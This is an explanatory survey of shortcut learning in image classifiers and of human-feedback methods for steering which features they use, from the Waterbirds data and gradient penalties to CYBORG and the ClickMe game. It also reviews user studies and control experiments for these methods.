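# Human feedback for steering the features that image classifiers learn, and whether it can scale

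## How classifiers come to rely on unintended features, and what people can tell them

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as "waterbird" and "landbird". A training procedure fits its rules to a collection of labelled pictures, and those rules can include any pattern that helps predict the labels, even one unrelated to what the labels mean. A classifier can therefore give right answers for reasons its makers never intended, and make mistakes when those patterns no longer match the labels. In one family of remedies, people provide more than labels. They look at what the classifier has picked up, or at the pictures themselves, and say which patterns should count.

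*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) collects some well-known cases. One classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and another recognised wolves by the snow behind them. A network for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on markers that differed between hospitals, some of which had more pneumonia patients than others. Researchers call this shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums.

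### The Waterbirds data

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a data set in which the fault is easy to count. They cut birds out of photographs, labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all the rest "landbird", and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the birds of each kind were on the matching background and 5% were on the other. *Effective Guidance for Model Attention with Simple Yes-no Annotations* (Lee, Payani and Chau, 2024) gives the counts. The last column shows how a classifier would do if it ignored the bird and answered "waterbird" whenever it detected water.

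| Group | Training images | Accuracy of the background rule |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 100% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 100% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0% |

The background rule gets 4,555 of the 4,795 images right, or 95%.

A feature is a pattern in images that a model can detect and use for its prediction: a beak, a texture, a stretch of water. In a photograph labelled "waterbird", the bird's shape is a core feature because it is part of what the label means. The background is a spurious feature, since it correlates with the correct label in the training data but isn't part of the label's meaning. Spurious features do not always do damage, since people use context too. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) calls them "harmful" only when they trigger a class with no object of that class in the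 picture. In its example, several classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, gave the label "hummingbird" to a photograph of a bird feeder with no bird.

The background rule looks successful when judged by ordinary accuracy, the share of all images that a model gets right. Testing on held-out images from the same source does not reveal the problem, because they contain the same coincidence. Delzer and Bender therefore compute accuracy separately for each combination of label and spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of these figures, and mean group accuracy is their unweighted average. The background rule has a worst-group accuracy of 0% and a mean group accuracy of 50%.

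The Waterbirds test set also exposes the fault. Half of its 1,284 waterbirds and half of its 4,510 landbirds appear on each background, so the background rule gets exactly half the images right. But "average accuracy" on Waterbirds can still mislead, because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the *training* set, which brings the background rule's score back to 95%.

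Real networks come close to this caricature. After a single pass through the training images, a network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way had an average test accuracy of 93.8% and a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. After 300 passes, it classified every training image correctly, including the 240 exceptions. Its average test accuracy was then 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was still only 60.0%. Probably it had partly memorised the exceptions instead of learning what they had in common.

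To measure accuracy by group, someone has to suspect that the classifier relies on the background and then record the background of every test image. Estimates for rare groups are also unreliable. In most of Delzer and Bender's experiments, the rarest group had two images among the 200 held back for tuning, so accuracy on that group could only be 0, 50 or 100%.

### When the data do not settle the rule

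Without the 240 exceptions, the rules "go by the bird" and "go by the background" would both score 100% on the remaining 4,555 images. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, call such data underspecified, meaning that two or more rules fit them equally well. Formally, they consider the set of all rules whose expected loss on the training distribution is at most some small number ε. If rules in that set disagree about other images, neither the training data nor any held-out sample from the same distribution can show which is right. This becomes a problem under distribution shift, when the model has to classify images that differ from those it trained on.

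In their illustration, cows stand on grass and camels on sand. A classifier that recognizes the animals and one that recognizes the backgrounds both label these pictures perfectly, but the label for one picture of a cow in the desert is enough to distinguish the two classifiers.

When two rules fit the training data equally well, training favors one of them. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, made images of five by five pixels in which either of two rules separated the classes perfectly, one about the four corners and one about three pixels at the top. Their network consistently learned the corner rule across random starts.

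Waterbirds is an old test, and some systems now do well on it. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, remark that it no longer challenges multimodal language models, which take in both pictures and text, and *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy above 90% even with no exceptions in the training set. Recent models still rely on unintended features, though. Hosseini and colleagues ranked photographs by whether they contained things that usually accompany an object, such as a street around a fire hydrant. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini (a small OpenAI model from 2024) recognised objects 88.0% of the time with the most influential companion present and 67.6% without it. The researchers found significant gaps in every model they tried, including Qwen-3.5-9B from 2026. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*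 (2024) documents the same kind of reliance in models that learn without labels. According to *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), neither greater model size nor training without labels removes this reliance by itself.

### How training picks up a feature

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given an image, it outputs a probability for each class. The loss is a penalty computed from that output. The usual choice, cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label, so a probability of 0.95 gives a loss of 0.05, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.05 gives 3.0. The gradient lists, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that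 lowers the loss, then repeats with the next batch of images.

This procedure takes no account of what a label means. On Waterbirds, a network that assigns 50% probability to each answer has an average loss of 0.69. If it learns to assign 95% to the kind of bird that usually appears with the background, the average falls to 0.20, even though it uses no feature of the bird itself. About three quarters of the remaining loss comes from the 240 images that break this pattern, which make up a twentieth of the data.

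LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved for a simple network that this kind of start can prevent it from learning the core feature. Their inputs are strings of plus and minus ones. The correct label depends on whether the first two entries differ (the core feature), so neither entry predicts it alone. The third entry (the spurious feature) agrees with the label in most examples. The network learns the third entry first, and exponentially fast. Once it classifies this majority of examples with confidence, they produce little gradient, so learning slows and the core feature stays suppressed. As the strings get longer, accuracy tends to 100% on the majority and 0% on the exceptions. This happens with roughly as many training examples as would be enough to learn the real rule if the third entry were uninformative. The theorem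 requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero. For a fixed share, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the real rule but also keeps the spurious feature.

### Features learned and features relied on

A neuron is one unit in the chain. It multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and in most image networks outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Neurons in late layers often respond to something a person can recognise, such as a part of an object. The last layer but one yields the embedding, the list of numbers by which the model represents the image internally. It has 2,048 entries in ResNet-50, a standard network that many of these experiments use. The final layer computes the score of each class from the embedding as a weighted sum:

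score of class *k* = *w*₁*φ*₁ + *w*₂*φ*₂ + … + *b*

Here the *φ*s are the entries of the embedding, the *w*s are the weights that class *k* gives them, and *b* is a constant.

A model can therefore fail in its embedding or in its final weights. If the embedding contains no usable information about the bird, the model has not learned the core feature. If the information is there but the final weights favour the water, the model has learned the core feature but does not rely on it.

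In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used their own variants of Waterbirds to test whether a network that relies on backgrounds has also learned bird features. They trained a network on images in which every bird had the expected background. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% when the test birds were placed on plain grey, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The first network had therefore learned the bird features, despite its poor accuracy on ordinary images. They propose leaving the embedding unchanged and retraining only the final layer, on a small set with balanced backgrounds.

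How far this carries over is in dispute. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem suggests the opposite, but the two results are compatible because the Waterbirds network had already trained on ImageNet, which contains plenty of birds, whereas the network in the theorem starts from random weights. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images made of two halves, with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top as the spurious feature and something harder below as the core feature. When the top digit predicted the label perfectly, worst-group accuracy was 0%. They could still recover the core feature from the embedding with high accuracy when the lower half was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or truck. A core feature seems to be at risk when it is much harder than the spurious one *and* exceptions to the spurious correlation are very rare or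 absent. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that retraining the last layer can raise worst-group accuracy and still leave the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Saliency maps

Before people can object to what a model bases its predictions on, they need some way to see it. The usual way is a saliency map, a computed picture of how much each part of an image influenced the prediction.

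*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes a saliency map from input gradients. Training measures how the loss changes with each weight, whereas this method holds the weights fixed and measures how the score of a class changes with each pixel. It takes the derivative of the score with respect to the pixel's red, green and blue values and keeps the largest absolute value of the three. The brightest pixels in the map are those where a tiny change would move the score most. The map is quick to compute and has the same resolution as the image. However, it describes only small changes, and Ross and colleagues caution that these gradients can be too small to be informative when the model is far from changing its answer.

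Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, works from a late layer instead of the pixels. Each neuron in such a layer scans the whole image and produces a coarse grid of responses, its feature map *A*ₖ. For a class with score *y*, the method has two steps:

*α*ₖ = average over all grid cells of ∂*y*/∂*A*ₖ

map = max(0, *α*₁*A*₁ + *α*₂*A*₂ + …)

The number *α*ₖ measures how strongly neuron *k* pushes the score up. The sum then shows where the influential neurons responded, and the maximum discards evidence against the class. Suppose one neuron responds to wings with *α* = 0.2 and another responds to waves with *α* = 0.8. A grid cell with a full response to wings gets 0.2 and a cell with a full response to waves gets 0.8, so the map is brightest on the water. In the networks of the original paper, the grid had 14 by 14 cells, which is enough to tell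 a bird from the background but too coarse for much more. Neither kind of map shows *what* the model detected at a bright spot. If a duck's head is highlighted, the model could have detected the shape of the bill or the colour green.

### Kinds of judgment a person can give

The methods differ mainly in the question they put to people:

- Marking a region: a person paints over the lake and declares those pixels irrelevant.
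- Accepting or rejecting a saliency map: shown a highlighted photograph, a person answers yes or no to whether the highlight is mainly on the bird.
- Judging a neuron: a person sees the image patches that excite one neuron of a smile detector most, finds that they all show blond hair, and rejects it.
- Naming concepts: a person lists "webbed feet" and "hooked bill" as the things a bird classifier should go by. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) tests one classifier that reasons through concepts on Waterbirds.
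- Labelling an ambiguous image: a person says "cow" to a cow in the desert.
- Comparing images: given a duck on a lake, a duck on a lawn and an empty lake, a person picks the empty lake as the odd one out.

Where a person's judgment enters the network determines what it can change. In one version of their method, Lee, Payani and Chau delete the neurons that people reject and retrain only the last layer. This changes which features the model relies on but teaches it no new ones. The penalty that Ross and colleagues apply to marked regions acts on all the weights during training, so it can also affect which features form. The label on the desert cow selects between rules the model has already learned, so it is useful only if training has produced both. Odd-one-out choices involve no class labels and give information about which images should lie close together in the embedding, whatever the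 model later has to classify.

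## Marking the parts of an image that should count

Once people have marked regions of the training images as relevant or irrelevant, the training procedure can use those marks to change the network, either through the loss or through extra training images.

### The "right for the right reasons" loss

Ross and colleagues build the marks into the loss. Let *A* be 1 for every pixel that a person has marked as irrelevant and 0 for every other pixel. The loss has three terms:

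loss = prediction error + *λ*₁ × penalty on marked pixels + *λ*₂ × sum of squared weights

The prediction error is the usual cross-entropy. The last term, called weight decay, keeps the weights small, which is a standard precaution against fitting accidents of the training data. The middle term is new:

penalty = sum over all images and pixels of ( *A* × ∂/∂*x* [log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + …] )²

Here *x* is a pixel's value and the *p*s are the network's class probabilities. The derivative is an input gradient, like those used to make saliency maps, taken here for all classes at once. Multiplying by *A* removes the unmarked pixels from the penalty. An image without marks adds nothing to it, so a person does not have to mark every image.

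Take an invented image of two pixels, one on the bird and one on the lake, both with the value 1. A person has marked the lake. The network computes a score *s* = *w*(bird) × *x*(bird) + *w*(lake) × *x*(lake) and gives "waterbird", the correct label, the probability *p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˢ). For the lake pixel, the derivative works out at (1 − 2*p*) × *w*(lake). With *λ*₁ = 0.01 and *λ*₂ = 0.0001, three possible networks compare as follows:

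| Weight on bird | Weight on lake | *p* | Prediction error | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 5.12 | 0.100 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.20 | 0.051 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0 | 0.049 |

Prediction error alone cannot distinguish the three networks. Weight decay slightly favours the first two over the third but cannot distinguish them from each other. The penalty on the lake pixel gives the bird-based networks a lower total loss.

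Ross and colleagues penalize sensitivity to irrelevant pixels instead of requiring sensitivity to relevant ones. They point out that a relevant pixel's gradient shrinks when the network assigns high probability to its answer, so nobody knows in advance how large that gradient should be. They also prefer a penalty to deleting the marked pixels, because people's marks can be imprecise.

Accuracy on held-out images, the usual basis for choosing the strength *λ*₁, is a poor guide here because those images contain the same coincidence as the training set. Ross and colleagues recommend raising *λ*₁ until the first two terms are about equal in size, and they find that being wrong by a factor of ten matters little. If *λ*₁ is far too high, the network does no better than guessing. The two-pixel example suggests one reason. At *p* = 0.5 the factor 1 − 2*p* is zero, so the penalty is zero for a network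 that gives every image even odds.

The main test on images used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. Marking the squares as irrelevant raised test accuracy to about 96%, the level of a network trained on clean digits.

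The amount of marking needed varied widely. Networks trained on the five-by-five-pixel images described earlier always learned the corner rule, but marking the corners made them learn the other rule. This took about 1,000 marked images, or 5% of the data, but only 50 when every training batch included some marked images. Marking everything *except* the corners let the network reach 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 images, compared with almost 10,000 without marks.

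### Correcting explanations in a loop

Marking pixels in advance wastes effort if the network already ignores them, and it requires someone to guess what the network might pick up. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, describe a procedure called explanatory interactive learning, in which people respond to what the network has actually learned:

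1. The program selects an image, often one about which the network is uncertain.
2. The network predicts a label, and the program computes a map of what influenced the prediction.
3. If the label is wrong, the person corrects it. If the label is right but the map highlights something irrelevant, the person marks that part.
4. The program adds the corrected image to the training set, retrains the network and returns to the first step.

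Ordinary labelling has no way to record the second kind of correction in step 3, because the label was already right.

The marks can enter training through the penalty of Ross and colleagues or through CAIPI, a method that Stefano Teso and Kristian Kersting proposed in 2019. CAIPI turns each correction into extra training images. Suppose the network correctly labels a duck "waterbird" and the person marks the lake. CAIPI makes several copies of the photograph, replaces the lake in each with random values or with the same region from another image of the class, and keeps the label "waterbird". The lake now varies while the label stays the same, so it is less useful for prediction. In a linear classifier, if two copies that differ only in the lake must get the same score, the weight on that difference has to be zero. CAIPI needs no gradients, so it works with any kind of classifier, but it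 makes the training set larger.

Schramowski and colleagues compared the two methods on photographs of clothing with the same kind of corner squares. A simulated user marked every square perfectly. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one altered copy per training image, and 85% with three or five. The gradient penalty also gave 85%.

### Sugar beet leaves

The same 2020 study applied the loop to a real problem in plant biology. The researchers cut discs from healthy sugar beet leaves and from leaves they had infected with a fungus, laid them on a nutrient gel and photographed them in ordinary colour and with a hyperspectral camera, which records many wavelengths. A network trained on the hyperspectral images classified samples as healthy or infected with 99% accuracy (averaged over the two classes). This was suspicious, since only about half of the infected samples had visible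 spots.

Grad-CAM maps highlighted the leaf in healthy samples but the gel in infected ones, even where the leaf had obvious spots. Measurements confirmed that the gel under infected leaves reflected light differently.

A biologist decided that the background is never a valid reason for a classification, so the researchers could mask everything outside the leaf in every image. They applied the penalty at the last convolutional layer, from which Grad-CAM is computed, instead of at the pixels. Accuracy fell to 95%, and the maps now highlighted the leaf and often the spots. The team had no images free of the fault, so they overwrote the background of the test images. When they filled it with the average background colour, accuracy was 81% for the original network and 87% for the corrected one. When they used the average colour of whole images, accuracy was 50%, which is chance, for the original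 network and 82% for the corrected one.

The network trained on ordinary colour photographs was harder to correct. Its accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, and no penalty setting completely eliminated its reliance on the background. Schramowski and colleagues attribute this to the missing wavelengths, because the corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on light outside the visible range. Marking a spurious feature cannot add information about the core feature that the images lack.

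### Gender classification in 2026

In *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification*, Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues (2026) compared CAIPI, the gradient penalty and a hybrid of the two on photographs of men and women. Classifiers tend to rely on stereotyped surroundings and clothing in this task. The team selected 1,830 photographs from COCO, each with one person in the foreground, and the first author labelled half male and half female, leaving out unclear cases. EfficientNet-B0, the best of the standard networks they carried forward, reached 74.58% accuracy before any correction.

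Instead of asking people for feedback, the researchers used COCO's exact outline of each person and treated everything outside it as marked irrelevant. In each round the program chose five images, either uncertain ones or ones the network had classified correctly with more than 90% confidence. CAIPI then added one, three or five copies of each image with the background distorted. The researchers produced the maps with Grad-CAM or bounded logit attention (BLA), a module inside the network that learns which parts of the last feature maps to pass on.

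The table gives seven of their 23 results. "Overlap" is the Dice score, which is 1 when the highlighted area matches the person's outline exactly and 0 when the two share no area.

| Method | Images chosen | Overlap | Saliency on background | Accuracy | Women's share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 0.316 | 74% | 74.58% | 53.8% |
| CAIPI, 1 copy | uncertain | 0.343 | 70% | 75.42% | 52.8% |
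| CAIPI, 5 copies | uncertain | 0.229 | 82% | 71.19% | 48.7% |
| CAIPI, 5 copies | confident | 0.502 | 58% | 66.10% | 52.0% |
| Penalty, BLA | confident | 0.356 | 64% | 72.35% | 53.0% |
| Hybrid, Grad-CAM, 1 copy | confident | 0.487 | 51% | 73.32% | 52.9% |
| Hybrid, BLA, 1 copy | confident | 0.463 | 54% | 74.85% | 53.2% |

Most settings moved the maps towards the person, and CAIPI and the hybrid did so more than the penalty alone. Images classified with high confidence usually worked better than uncertain ones, the reverse of the usual advice when people only supply labels. Accuracy mostly fell, and the rise from 74.58% to 75.42% amounts to about two photographs in a test set of 257. The hybrid with BLA and one copy looks like the best compromise, since it improved the maps considerably and left accuracy unchanged.

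The evidence on bias is much weaker. Satriani and colleagues count a more even split of errors between men and women as a gain in fairness. Their main example is CAIPI with confident images and five copies, where women's share of the errors fell from 53.8% to 52.0%. But the accuracies imply that total errors on the 257 images rose from about 65 to about 87. The number of misclassified women rose from about 35 to about 45, and more men were misclassified too. The two most even splits in the study came from the two settings whose maps overlapped least with the person. With only 65 errors, chance can shift such a share by about six percentage points, so both the original imbalance and its reduction could be noise. The outlines also include clothing, so these corrections could not have discouraged stereotypes about dress.

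### CYBORG: rewarding agreement with human maps

The penalty of Ross and colleagues discourages reliance on the wrong regions but expresses no preference among the rest. CYBORG, which Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2024), in *Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency*, develop, compares the whole saliency map with a human importance map, a picture gathered from people of which parts matter:

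loss = (1 − *α*) × difference between the two maps − *α* × log(probability of the correct class)

With *α* = 1 this is ordinary training. The model's map is the sum of the feature maps in the last convolutional layer, each multiplied by its final-layer weight for the class in question. Boyd and colleagues scale both maps to run from 0 to 1 and shrink the human map to the coarse grid of the model's map. They tried several measures of the difference between the maps, and for a new task they recommend *α* = 0.75 with structural similarity, an index of how alike two images are overall.

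They tested it on three tasks with little training data. For synthetic faces, 363 people recruited online saw a real and a generated face side by side, decided which was which, and painted the regions that supported their decision. For irises, volunteers at the University of Notre Dame did much the same with genuine images and ones that could fool an iris scanner. For chest X-rays, the maps came from tracking radiologists' eyes while they dictated their reports, so the radiologists had no extra work to do.

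The scores below are for DenseNet-121, one of three networks tested. Each score is an area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network ranks a random abnormal or fake image above a random normal one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Task | Training images | Ordinary training | Automated masks | Human maps | Data that ordinary training needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
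| Synthetic faces | 1,821 | 0.528 | 0.615 | 0.714 | more than 10× |
| Irises | 765 | 0.881 | 0.900 | 0.929 | 2.6× |
| Chest X-rays | 1,988 | 0.734 | 0.739 | 0.762 | 6.1× |

The other two networks gave the same ranking, with multiples of 2.4 for irises and 5.3 and 5.5 for X-rays. The figure for faces needs qualifying because the test set included faces from generators that were absent from training. The extra training images all came from the old generators, so more of them could not have helped much. Boyd and colleagues wanted to know what human maps add when data are scarce, and were not trying to beat the best existing detectors.

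The researchers also replaced the human maps with automated masks from existing segmentation programs, which outlined the face without the hair, the iris without the eyelids, or the area around the lungs. Training with these masks beat ordinary training in all nine combinations of task and network, though human maps always did better. For faces, the researchers also tried finer masks of the eyes, brows, nose, mouth and ears, after noticing that people marked these most. The finer masks raised the DenseNet score from 0.615 to 0.670, still below the 0.714 reached with human maps.

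### The people who give the feedback

Real users, unlike simulated ones, do not always mark the right region. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) tested whether users' feedback depends on the order in which they see a model's successes and failures. Such an effect would be a flaw built into the feedback loop, because the program decides the order. Across two experiments, 713 people saw heavily blurred photographs of faces, each with a box that supposedly showed what a fictitious classifier had relied on. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it onto the face.

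In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 images. One group saw most of the wrong boxes early, another saw most of them late, and a third saw them spread evenly. All three groups did about equally well, with boxes that covered 75–76% of the true face area on average. The only clear effect of order was a small one on difficult images with a wrong box, where the boxes of people who had seen many errors early overlapped the model's by 19%, compared with 24% in the other groups. In the second experiment, 354 people did two sessions and believed that the model had been updated in between. Their agreement with the model in the second session did not depend on how good it had been in the first.

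Order is therefore a minor concern, but accuracy may be a larger one. When the model's box was wrong, people's corrected boxes covered only 69% of the face on average in both experiments. The blur and the time limit made the task harder than it needs to be, but experiments with perfect simulated marks probably still overstate what real marks would achieve.

Giving feedback may also change what people think of the system. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, had 107 people review a simulated face detector whose accuracy stayed at 80%. Some only judged whether each result was correct, while others also deleted and redrew the boxes. Some believed that the system was learning from them. The abstract reports that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy, but the detailed results are weaker. Trust did not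 differ significantly, and the difference in estimated accuracy narrowly missed significance. However, people who redrew boxes were more likely to judge that the system had got worse over time. Believing that it was learning made no difference. Some of the data came from an earlier experiment by the same group, so the study does not independently replicate that experiment's finding of lower trust.

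In two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, the system sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants chose better words, but this had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy, and all groups thought the system was improving when it was not. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember obvious errors that they correct, whereas choosing words feels like teaching the system their own view. This explanation is plausible, but images and text differ in other ways, and no experiment varied subjectivity alone.

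Seeing wrong explanations seems to matter more than correcting them. Schramowski and colleagues showed 106 people a simulated classifier whose accuracy rose to 100%. Those who saw explanations settling on the wrong rule lost trust in it even though its answers were right. This reaction makes sense only if the explanations accurately show how the classifier decides, and the main objection to all these methods starts with whether they do.

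### Can the map change while the model stays the same?

Training on saliency maps rewards a network for better reasons only as far as the maps reflect those reasons. In the two-pixel image, suppose the score rises with the lake pixel until that pixel reaches 0.5 and then stays flat. If the pixel's value is 1, changing it slightly has no effect, so the gradient and the penalty are both zero, yet blanking it out would still change the answer. Grad-CAM has a different flaw. Each cell in a late layer combines information from a wide area of the image, so a map can be bright on the leaf even when the cell there contains information from the gel around it.

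The test with overwritten backgrounds in the sugar beet study is therefore better evidence than its saliency maps, because the rise from 50% to 82% does not depend on any saliency method. The gender study has no comparable test on altered images.

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) examined the link between a network's saliency maps and how well it generalizes. Its first experiment used synthetic images in which the class depended on whether there were one or two crosses. A box in the left or right corner indicated the correct class in training but the wrong class in testing. An ordinary network scored an AUC of 0, so it had learned only the box. The gradient penalty and related methods moved the maps off the box and improved the scores. But a control network, trained with everything outside the crosses scrambled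 so that it could not learn the box, classified the test images well even though its maps still highlighted the box.

They then built two medical imaging tasks in which disease was correlated with the hospital or the angle of the X-ray, and changed that correlation in the test set. On these tasks the methods did improve accuracy under the shift, but networks with better-looking maps were not consistently more accurate. Some spurious features may have no location to mark. For instance, X-rays from different hospitals can differ in overall contrast, which a mask can't remove.

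Better maps can still be useful. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) calls a map plausible if it resembles the human one and faithful if it reflects what the model uses. The paper tests faithfulness by hiding the highlighted parts, which should lower the model's confidence, and by keeping only those parts, which should preserve it. It analyzes four million predictions in visual question answering, where a model answers a question about a picture. Among the most faithful maps, the model was right about 90% of the time when the map closely matched the human one and about 12.5% of the time when it matched least. Among unfaithful maps, plausibility had almost no relationship with accuracy.

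### Random and wrong maps as controls

Even a real gain in accuracy might not come from what people marked. Any extra term in the loss makes it harder to fit the training data closely, an effect known as regularisation, and this alone can improve accuracy when the training data are misleading. The obvious check is to replace the human marks with meaningless ones.

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, did so for two methods of visual question answering that use human guidance. Models for this task often guess from the question alone, so the researchers used a data set, VQA-CPv2, in which the common answers differ between training and testing. One method, HINT, trains the model so that its ranking of image regions matches a human ranking. The other, SCR, penalises it when an unimportant region influences the correct answer more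 than an important one. These are their test accuracies:

| Guidance | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant regions (the human scores reversed) | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, new in every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between kinds of guidance were not significant. Accuracy on the training set fell in every case, which suggests that the methods worked by making the models less likely to guess common answers. Shrestha and colleagues then got 48.9% without guidance by also training the model to score every answer as zero on 1% of the data. Models trained with human guidance did rely on relevant regions more often than the other variants, but a relevant region was the strongest influence on only 30% of correct answers for HINT and 20% for SCR.

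Ying and colleagues replied with a method that passes the same check. VisFIS combines four demands: the model should answer correctly from the important regions alone, be uncertain when given only the unimportant ones, be insensitive to the unimportant ones, and produce maps like the human ones. These are its accuracies on test questions with a shifted distribution of answers:

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
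|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Hiding random regions | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| VisFIS, real importance scores | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS, random importance scores | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

Random scores turned the gain into a loss, so regularisation cannot explain the gain. Five earlier methods, including HINT and SCR, mostly failed to beat training without importance scores. Of the three datasets, only VQA-HAT has scores from people, who used a mouse to uncover parts of a blurred picture. The scores in the other two were derived automatically from computer-generated scenes or annotated objects. On VQA-HAT, the advantage over hiding random regions was 1.9 percentage points.

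Poor guidance may account for some of the failures. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) reports that many training and test questions concern objects missing from the visual information the model receives, so no guidance could lead it to the right region. In GQA, matching objects by position alone labelled an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while matching by meaning found 2.6, so more than half of the objects labelled by position were irrelevant.

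For image classification, Boyd and colleagues ran the fullest set of controls. They trained CYBORG with random noise, with inverted human maps, and with one fixed blob in the centre of every image. The AUC scores for DenseNet-121 were:

| Map used in training | Faces | Irises | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.528 | 0.881 | 0.734 |
| Random noise | 0.559 | 0.889 | 0.699 |
| Inverted human maps | 0.460 | 0.823 | 0.444 |
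| Central blob | 0.754 | 0.848 | 0.726 |
| Human maps | 0.714 | 0.929 | 0.762 |

For irises and X-rays, the content of the maps matters. Noise did little or some harm, and inverted maps did a lot. For faces, however, the central blob beat the human maps on all three networks. On one of them, Inception v3, even noise (0.675) and inverted maps (0.662) came close to the human maps (0.704) and far exceeded ordinary training (0.555). Boyd and colleagues attribute the blob's success to having aligned and cropped every face, so that its inner features always lay in the middle. For data this uniform, one map for the whole set worked better than the regions that 363 people had painted image by image.

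## The ClickMe game and training on human importance maps

CYBORG used human maps for fewer than 2,000 images per task, while a standard ImageNet classifier trains on about 1.28 million. To gather maps at closer to that scale, Thomas Serre's group at Brown University built ClickMe, an online game in which players mark images. The researchers then used the maps to compare dozens of networks with people and to train networks that agree more closely with people.

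### From two players to one

*What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?* (Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2017) describes the first version of the game, Clicktionary, which needed two players. The "teacher" saw a photograph and dragged the mouse over the parts that would best identify the object. The "student" started with a blank canvas, on which those parts appeared in patches of 18 by 18 pixels, and typed guesses until one was right. Teams scored better when they used fewer patches, which encouraged teachers to start with the most informative part. After the first click, patches kept appearing under the cursor, each close to the last, so teachers couldn't reveal the object's outline by scattering patches over it.

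Averaging the patches over all pairs of players gave an importance map for each image. Players agreed closely about what mattered. When the researchers split them into two random halves, the halves' maps had a rank correlation of 0.88 in one experiment and 0.79 in another, where 1 means identical pixel rankings. The human maps agreed much less with saliency maps from VGG16, a standard network of the time. The best of three methods for computing the saliency maps gave a correlation of 0.33, and input gradients gave 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero.

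The game stalled at a few hundred images because two people had to be online at the same moment. New arrivals sat in a virtual waiting room, and anyone still alone after two minutes played against a network, in a game whose data the researchers left out. ClickMe, which Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning What and Where to Attend*, introduced, makes the network the permanent student. A round goes as follows:

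1. The player sees an ImageNet photograph with the name of its category above it.
2. The player clicks and paints over the most informative parts. Bubbles of 14 by 14 pixels follow the cursor until the round ends.
3. The network receives only the painted parts, in slightly larger patches of 21 by 21 pixels so that it can recognise the object within a few seconds.
4. The round ends when the correct category is among the network's five best guesses, or after 7 seconds.
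5. The player earns points in proportion to the time left, and none if time runs out.

About half of the rounds ended without recognition, but the researchers kept those maps too. They ran 25 contests with gift cards for the top scorers. Between February and September 2017, 1,235 people played an average of 380 images each and produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 different images. Players usually marked the faces of animals and the fronts of vehicles.

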